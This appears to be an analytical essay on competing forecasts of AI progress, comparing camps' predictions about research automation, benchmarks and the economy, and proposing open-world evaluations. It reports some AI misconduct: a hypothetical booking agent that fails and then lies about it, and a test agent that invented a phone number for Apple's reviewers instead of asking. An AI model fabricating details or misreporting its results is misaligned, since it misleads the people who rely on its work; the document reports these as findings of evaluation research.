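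The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median of 2050 applies only if this happens. On these figures, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or about 40%, and an unconditional median would be later. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no slowdown. If there were a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent the event, a forecast of 65% without a slowdown would fall to about 46%.

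But definitions and conditions explain only part of the gap. AI that can automate all white-collar work is much the same as AI that beats nearly every professional at non-physical work. One group gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the other's median forecast is more than twenty years later. The institute ran its survey before METR's report, so its next survey may show earlier dates, but a gap this large is mostly a real disagreement.

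The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel substantially underestimates progress. Entrants in an AI forecasting contest overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the best was 81%, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

### Test scores

Forecasters who expected fast progress predicted too much for 2025, but their forecasts have done well since. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who already expected rapid progress and still found two new coding models well above his expectations. He raised his expectations, and the next models surprised him again. People who thought current methods had stopped producing progress did worst. Narayanan and Kapoor did fairly well because they had accepted that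 AI might match experts on most benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.

Many enthusiasts were also wrong. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, marks as mostly false Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. None did, but OpenAI announced a proof of one of the problems in September 2026, and Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. McLau's forecast was therefore closer to the truth than a forecast that AI would need another twenty years, although nobody could have marked the twenty-year forecast wrong in 2025.

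### Research automation

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. About a year later METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of a large acceleration at Anthropic. People still choose the research and make the most important decisions, so full recursive self-improvement hasn't happened, but "nowhere close" now looks too strong. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic's list of forecasts, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. Whether that turns out to be right may depend on how "meaningfully" is interpreted.

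The fast side has therefore predicted the direction of change better, but its advantage is smaller here than on test scores. Its forecasters had lowered their estimates of how much AI helps with research just before the evidence for that help grew, and OpenAI's data are still consistent with slower progress. Naam also observes that, according to influential forecasts, AI should by next year do tasks on its own that would take people years. In the companies' records of everyday work, AI is far from doing so.

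In 2025 Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition included being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research made the prediction testable and judged it unlikely to come true. Claude now does mathematics that would win any prize in the field, but it still designs poor evaluations and can't be left to run a research programme. With a few weeks or months to go, Redwood's judgement looks right.

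### Economic effects

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have turned out very differently from forecasts of the wider economy. Even enthusiasts underestimated revenue. "AI 2027" forecast that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, but Reuters reported, from a single source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

Forecasts of gradual change have been more accurate about the wider economy. Growth and total employment still look fairly ordinary, as Narayanan and Kapoor and the economists who stress weak links expected. This is a modest success, because a forecast that next year's growth will resemble last year's is nearly always right. These results also don't contradict "AI 2027", which predicts that the large economic changes will come after AI has automated research.

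A good record on one kind of forecast is weak evidence that a forecaster will be right about the others, because each depends on something different. Predicting test scores mostly requires knowing how fast a trend is moving, and forecasters can correct their mistakes as new results arrive every few weeks. Predicting an intelligence explosion also requires knowing how quickly research gets harder. Economic forecasts depend on what companies, courts and customers will do with a system that doesn't exist yet.

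Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. It warns against equating the two beliefs, since someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take decades. It cites Lifland, who disagrees a good deal with Mechanize's founders, Erdil and Besiroglu, about how much benchmarks mean. Both sides could make identical, correct forecasts of every test score for the next two years and still disagree about as much as they do now on when AI will transform the economy.

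## Observations that would tell the positions apart

People can agree about the next few years of AI even if they disagree about the next few decades. In July 2025 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", spent two days at a workshop with Kapoor and the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. They were surprised not to find any. Carlini then brought the two camps together to write an essay, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

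The camps agreed so much because both expected AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. They thought that until then, people would mostly switch to other tasks when AI took over theirs, and industries would hand work over to AI gradually. They disagreed about how long this period would last and what would come after it.

### How the shared expectations have held up

| What both sides expected | By when | Late 2026 |
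|---|---|---|
| AI may beat experts on every benchmark in the leading companies' 2025 technical reports | 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI may still be unreliable at everyday tasks, such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Still plausible |
| People still do most work, and the world looks much as it did in 2025 | Early 2029 | True so far |
| AI can't discover new science independently | Early 2029 | Strained by the new mathematics |
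| Strong AGI probably hasn't arrived | 2029 | Kokotajlo and Lifland now doubt this |
| AI speeds up research, but not dramatically, and can't work alone for long periods | Until strong AGI | Most strained |

The benchmark forecast was bolder than it sounds because it was about a single system that nobody had tuned for each test. It even included the possibility that the system would master ARC-AGI-3, which hadn't come out yet. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% on that test, or 99.9% with the more generous software.

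Kokotajlo and his co-authors, writing jointly with Narayanan and Kapoor, used booking a flight to Paris as an example of an everyday task. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure but wouldn't send the customer to London. They thought that even in 2029 an AI might get lost on the airline's website, fail to book anything and then lie about it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected that such flaws could plausibly disappear within five years and probably would within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer. An unreliable booking agent in 2029 would therefore fit both views, but one in 2036 would count against Kokotajlo's.

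The two camps no longer agree about strong AGI. In the joint essay, Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. A year later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028, if nobody slows down substantially. That is roughly the joint essay's definition of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't made a similar change, so the two camps now have the near-term disagreement that participants failed to find at the workshop.

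Some evidence against the last expectation in the table appeared almost at once. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe a January 2026 experiment in which hundreds of agents worked for a week without interruption to build a web browser. The browser could display simple websites but was far from a finished product. By then, agents could clearly keep working for long periods, although the results still needed human work.

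Whether research has sped up "dramatically" depends on the definition. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy requires overall progress to be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the company's fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet this definition. If so, the joint authors' expectation is failing at one company at least, unless strong AGI is already here, which nobody claims.

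### Why shared expectations teach little

An observation favours one view over another only if one view made it more likely. Suppose someone considers the intelligence-explosion view and the normal-technology view equally likely, and ignores all others for the moment. The probabilities below are invented:

| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance on the explosion view | Chance on the normal view | Belief in the explosion view if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
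|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts on a certain benchmark | 95% | 85% | From 50% to 53% | From 50% to 25% |
| AI triples the pace of progress at several companies | 60% | 5% | From 50% to 92% | From 50% to 30% |

If AI beats the experts, the odds in favour of the explosion view rise by a factor of only about 1.12 (95/85). If the pace triples, they rise by a factor of 12 (60/5).

The last column is less intuitive. We learn little when an event both sides expect happens, but quite a lot when it doesn't. On the explosion view, AI had only a 5% chance of failing the benchmark, against 15% on the normal view, so a failure would cut the odds of the explosion view relative to the normal view to a third of what they were. The joint forecast about benchmarks could have counted against Kokotajlo's side in this way, but AI has kept improving.

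Many small pieces of evidence do not necessarily add up to strong evidence. If ten results each favor one position over another by a factor of 1.12, together they favor it by a factor of about 3, but only if the results are independent. Scores on ten benchmarks usually rise together because companies test the same models on all of them, so the tenth result adds very little to the first.

### Predictions that differ

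A reader of the joint essay asked which observations in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The joint authors said they were still working on measures that would tell their two futures apart. The table below is one attempt at such measures, covering all four positions. "Stated" means that holders of the position have made the prediction themselves or that it closely follows their words. "Inferred" means that the prediction follows from their premises, but they might reject it. Dates in brackets are reasonable times to check, not always the holders' own deadlines.

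| Observation | Normal-technology | Limits | Intelligence-explosion | Broad-automation | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at least doubles the pace of progress at several companies for a year or more (end of 2028) | Some speed-up, no sudden jump (stated) | Fades as easy gains run out (inferred) | Yes, and the pace keeps rising (stated) | Ends early for lack of chips (stated) | About twofold at Anthropic, with AI probably the main cause; small increase at OpenAI |
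| Reviewers who don't know the source accept research that AI did alone (end of 2027) | Possible, but no explosion follows (stated) | Not with present methods (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Only once AI can do most other jobs too (stated) | Not shown; experts who knew the source rejected two papers |
| AI does everyday tasks reliably (2030 to 2035) | Probably later (stated) | Not with present methods (inferred) | Plausibly by 2030, probably by 2035 (stated) | Yes, as AI takes over ordinary work (inferred) | Not yet |
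| Delay between AI doing a whole job well and cheaply and most firms using it deeply (every year) | Years to decades (stated) | No common prediction | Months to a few years (inferred) | Fairly short for each job (inferred) | Too few whole jobs to tell |
| Computing cost of each step of progress (2027 to 2030) | No clear prediction | Rises until progress slows (inferred; Ord expects slowing from 2027) | Better methods offset much of the rise (inferred) | Keeps rising because experiments need chips (inferred) | Research spending per step is rising, but progress continues |
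| The leader's gap (end of 2028) | Stays small (inferred) | Shrinks as rivals reach the same limit (inferred) | May stay at months, but is worth far more progress (inferred) | Stays small (inferred) | About seven weeks at the top; about seven months to Chinese models |
| Unemployment and labour's share of income (2035) | Most people find other work (stated); labour's share changes slowly (inferred) | Little lasting change (inferred) | Little change before strong AGI (stated), then a steep fall in both jobs and labour's share (inferred) | Waves of job losses before AI is very powerful (stated); labour's share falls (inferred) | No widespread job losses; a gap among young workers in exposed jobs |
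| Output growth (2045) | Gradual improvement (stated) | Ordinary with present methods (inferred) | Ordinary at first, extreme after AI automates research (stated) | Doubling every year or two, but probably not before 2045 (stated) | Ordinary |

The limits view has more "inferred" entries in the table than any other view, because its supporters have mostly explained what present methods lack and have rarely said what they expect to see in the economy.

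#### Research

The pace of progress is probably the best single test, provided several companies measure it in the same way. A doubling at Anthropic alone wouldn't be enough, because the company might be recovering from a few slow years. That explanation would become much less plausible if OpenAI and Google also doubled their pace after AI took over more of their research.

The explosion side has also committed itself to fairly early dates. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive:

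- Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that employees report gives mid-2028.
- Their full model, restricted to futures that match METR's estimate for November, gives a median of February 2027.

These dates span about a year and a half. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi writes that, without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028. So if people still made most of the important research decisions at every company in 2029, and nobody had slowed down much, the explosion view would have lost a good deal of its support.

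Narayanan made the clearest opposing prediction in a September 2026 note responding to Anthropic's chart of how much research Claude "leads". He expects no discontinuity even if AI automates every task in most cognitive jobs. People would then do the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He points to programming, where many teams already let AI write nearly all the code but still need programmers and release software only moderately faster.

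His prediction should become testable as Claude's share rises from 26% towards 100%. But if research has weak links, research might speed up only gradually until AI has taken over almost everything, and then speed up very sharply. A smooth curve when Claude's share reaches 80% would therefore fit both views. The best evidence would come from the last few percent. Anthropic's highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%.

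The phrase "the work between the tasks" could also be stretched to cover whatever people happen to be doing. A company could avoid this problem by publishing how many hours of human research each new model takes. If those hours fell by 99% and progress didn't speed up much, Narayanan would have been right about something important. A 10% fall would be too small to test the claim properly.

Research that AI does alone is a better test of the limits view than of Narayanan's. He accepts that agents may soon overcome their lack of creativity and judgement, so an excellent paper by an AI wouldn't refute his view. It would be much stronger evidence against the claim that language models can't do original research at all.

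Choosing reviewers is difficult. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes ordinary blind peer review as overstretched, random and often poor, so an acceptance might just be luck. Its shadow evaluations used reviewers who knew the question extremely well, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers. In a better test, several human teams and several AI systems would answer the same unpublished question, and its original authors would grade the papers without knowing who wrote which. This would be expensive because people would have to do the research several times.

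In the July test, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and finished with more than half their budget for AI use unspent. They identified many of the weaknesses the experts later criticised, but added caveats instead of changing course. Companies could probably train agents to spend more of a budget, but training them to recognise when to abandon an approach seems harder. Improvement in that skill would therefore be stronger evidence against the limits view.

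#### The economy

The explosion view expects automated research to come before widespread job losses, while the broad-automation view expects the job losses first, so the order of events could tell the two apart. So far, research inside Anthropic has changed more than national employment has, which fits the explosion view slightly better.

Labour's share of income is harder to interpret than unemployment. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share collapses if machines can do everything but rises if a few essential tasks always need people. A rising share could therefore mean either that AI has automated little or that it has automated all but a few essential tasks. Output would distinguish the two cases, since people would be enormously richer in the second.

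Output growth is the slowest test, since another year at 2% would fit all four positions. The economist Noah Smith writes in his newsletter Noahpinion that businesses usually adopt a technology when it becomes useful enough to pay for itself. Productivity in that part of the economy then rises quickly, but only briefly. Steady improvement in AI could therefore produce a burst of growth in one industry and none in another. Measuring adoption in individual industries should give an earlier answer than national statistics.

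The gap between the leader and its rivals matters a great deal for the dominance doctrine, which requires the gap to widen, but it doesn't separate the four positions well. Researchers should measure the gap in ability as well as in months, because the same number of months is a larger difference in ability when progress is faster.

### What spoils the tests

#### Secrecy

Even a good test is worth less if outsiders can't check the result. In the invented example, seeing several companies triple their pace multiplied the odds by 12. Suppose instead that people see only a report of the pace, which is wrong 10% of the time in either direction. The chance of a report that the pace had tripled is 58% on the explosion view and 14% on the normal view, where most such reports would be false. Such a report multiplies the odds by only about 4.

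Other researchers can't fully check METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that some sceptics suspect a different cause for the acceleration, since Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but the sceptics can't examine all the data behind that conclusion.

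Public benchmarks could also show steady progress during the early months of an intelligence explosion if companies held back more of their best systems. The joint authors all thought that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and wanted information about capabilities, safety tests and incidents to reach the public quickly. Such disclosure would also make their disagreement much easier to settle.

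#### Deliberate slowdowns

Forecasters who predict an intelligence explosion do so on the condition that nobody slows down substantially. They could use that condition to excuse almost any missed date unless they say beforehand what counts as a substantial slowdown. A year-long ban on large training runs obviously should count, but a company's pledge to be careful shouldn't.

Most cases will fall in between, so adjusting a forecast would be better than discarding it. For example, in Lifland's model a 60- to 90-day waiting period causes a delay of about two months, so after such a rule a forecast of fully automated AI research in December 2027 should move only to February 2028. In a more drastic example from Smith, halving the pace of progress delays an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030.

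Slowdowns can also hide evidence that AI research no longer needs people. If governments required people to approve every important decision in that research, people would remain a bottleneck regardless of what AI could do alone. Narayanan considers that bottleneck essential for keeping control and would like regulators to focus on AI that improves itself with no human involvement. If they did, his prediction that people will stay involved could come true because of the law, and it would then be little evidence of what AI can do.

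#### Vague terms

"Recursive self-improvement" is the most troublesome term, because two people could take opposite sides of a bet on "recursive self-improvement by 2028" and both think they had won. Hyperdimensional distinguishes strong recursion from weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input into its own production. Programmers have long used AI to improve AI, so a forecast of recursive self-improvement in the weak sense has already come true, but a forecast that AI will develop its own successor with hardly any human control has not.

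Anthropic's threshold is much better because it includes a number, a comparison period and a cause. Even so, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company says only that it may do so soon. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what words such as "sustained" and "plausibly" mean. A company shouldn't be the only judge of whether it has crossed its own threshold.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of the normal-technology view as a causal framework in which AI affects society through deployment and people can influence every stage. They call this a very weak claim and say many readers will find it almost tautological. Such a weak claim is probably true, but it rules out very little. The view's predictions that organisations will take decades to adapt and that full task automation won't cause a discontinuity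 are more informative because they could prove wrong.

#### Explanations added afterwards

Forecasters should change their forecasting models when they learn something, but they can't then use the same evidence to confirm the new model. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AI would need, at 80% reliability, to automate all of a company's programming. He moved it from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this change alone brings his forecast date for that automation forward by about six months. The change may well have been right, but it was based on his judgement of one AI model, not on a prediction that had come true.

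In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would be long enough for fully automated coding. By August the group preferred to track company revenue and, above all, how much AI speeds up programmers. These measures may be closer to what matters. But anyone who can choose a new indicator after every surprise will eventually find one that supports their view, so the group should keep publishing results for the old ones as well.

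METR's estimate was unlikely under Kokotajlo's model, which his group had updated less than three months earlier. The result favours fast views over slow ones if it was even less likely under slow views, but it is also evidence against Kokotajlo's model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch in the model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion.

Critics of fast timelines can revise their views just as conveniently. Someone who said in 2024 that language models would never do original mathematics can now say that mathematics was always unusually easy for machines. This might be true, but it would be more convincing if they also named a kind of work they think AI won't do by 2030 and explained beforehand why success at it would change their mind.

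### Testing AI on real projects

Benchmarks are poor evidence for several rows of the table because they reward work that is easy to specify and grade. Kapoor and colleagues propose adding "open-world evaluations", in which an AI gets one long, messy project and people study in detail what it does. Five features distinguish these from ordinary benchmarks, although an evaluation doesn't need to have all of them:

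- The AI works in the real world, with real customers or websites.
- The project would take a person days or weeks.
- There is only one project, or a few.
- People may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability they want to test.
- Researchers read the record of the AI's actions and don't rely on a single score.

The fourth and most unusual feature of an open-world evaluation is that a person can help the agent past an obstacle. If a website requires proof that the user is human, a person can solve the puzzle and let the agent continue, whereas a benchmark would mark the agent as having failed. The result shows what AI can do in good conditions, which gives early warning of abilities that may soon become common.

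Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues set up CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), whose members have a range of expectations about AI, to run such evaluations regularly. In the first test, which Kapoor and colleagues published as a paper in May 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Writing the code was easier than the other steps, which included arranging security certificates, putting a privacy policy online, preparing screenshots and completing Apple's forms.

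The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, but a person had to help when it forgot where to find the login details the team had given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch doesn't work and one screenshot has formatting errors.

Approval took ten days. The agent checked for news every five minutes, which accounted for nearly all of the test's $1,000 cost. Building and submitting the app cost only about $25. People also spent about eight hours setting up the agent, though a spammer would need to do this only once.

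Both sides could cite this result. A faster agent would have saved almost no time, because the 45 minutes were a tiny part of the ten days, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect outside institutions to cause such delays. But the agent also did most of the tedious paperwork needed to turn a working program into a product people can download. If AI can do such paperwork in many industries, part of the slow process of adoption will speed up. The invented phone number did no harm here, but a false detail on a medical or tax form might.

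A single success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. An agent that completes such a project only 30% of the time still has a 30% chance of looking capable in a single test. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget wherever repeated tests are affordable. Without repeated tests, open-world evaluations can't reliably rank models, and they are better evidence that an ability exists than that a business could depend on it.

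Repeating the same project each year also has drawbacks. A later agent might find a description of the earlier test online and copy the solution. The software around the model may also improve. A reader of the study on open-ended research pointed out that some of the agents' failures, such as leaving their budget unspent, might come from this software rather than the model. Testing the same model with different software would help show which is responsible.

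Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their known views could affect how they design and interpret evaluations of AI research, so they want to include "adversarial collaborators" in future ones. Kokotajlo or Lifland would be obvious candidates. The two sides could agree on a project, the budget, the permitted help and the graders. Before the agent starts, each side could publish its probability of success. If the probabilities were close, such as 95% and 85%, the result would do little to tell the positions apart, and they could choose a different project before spending the money.
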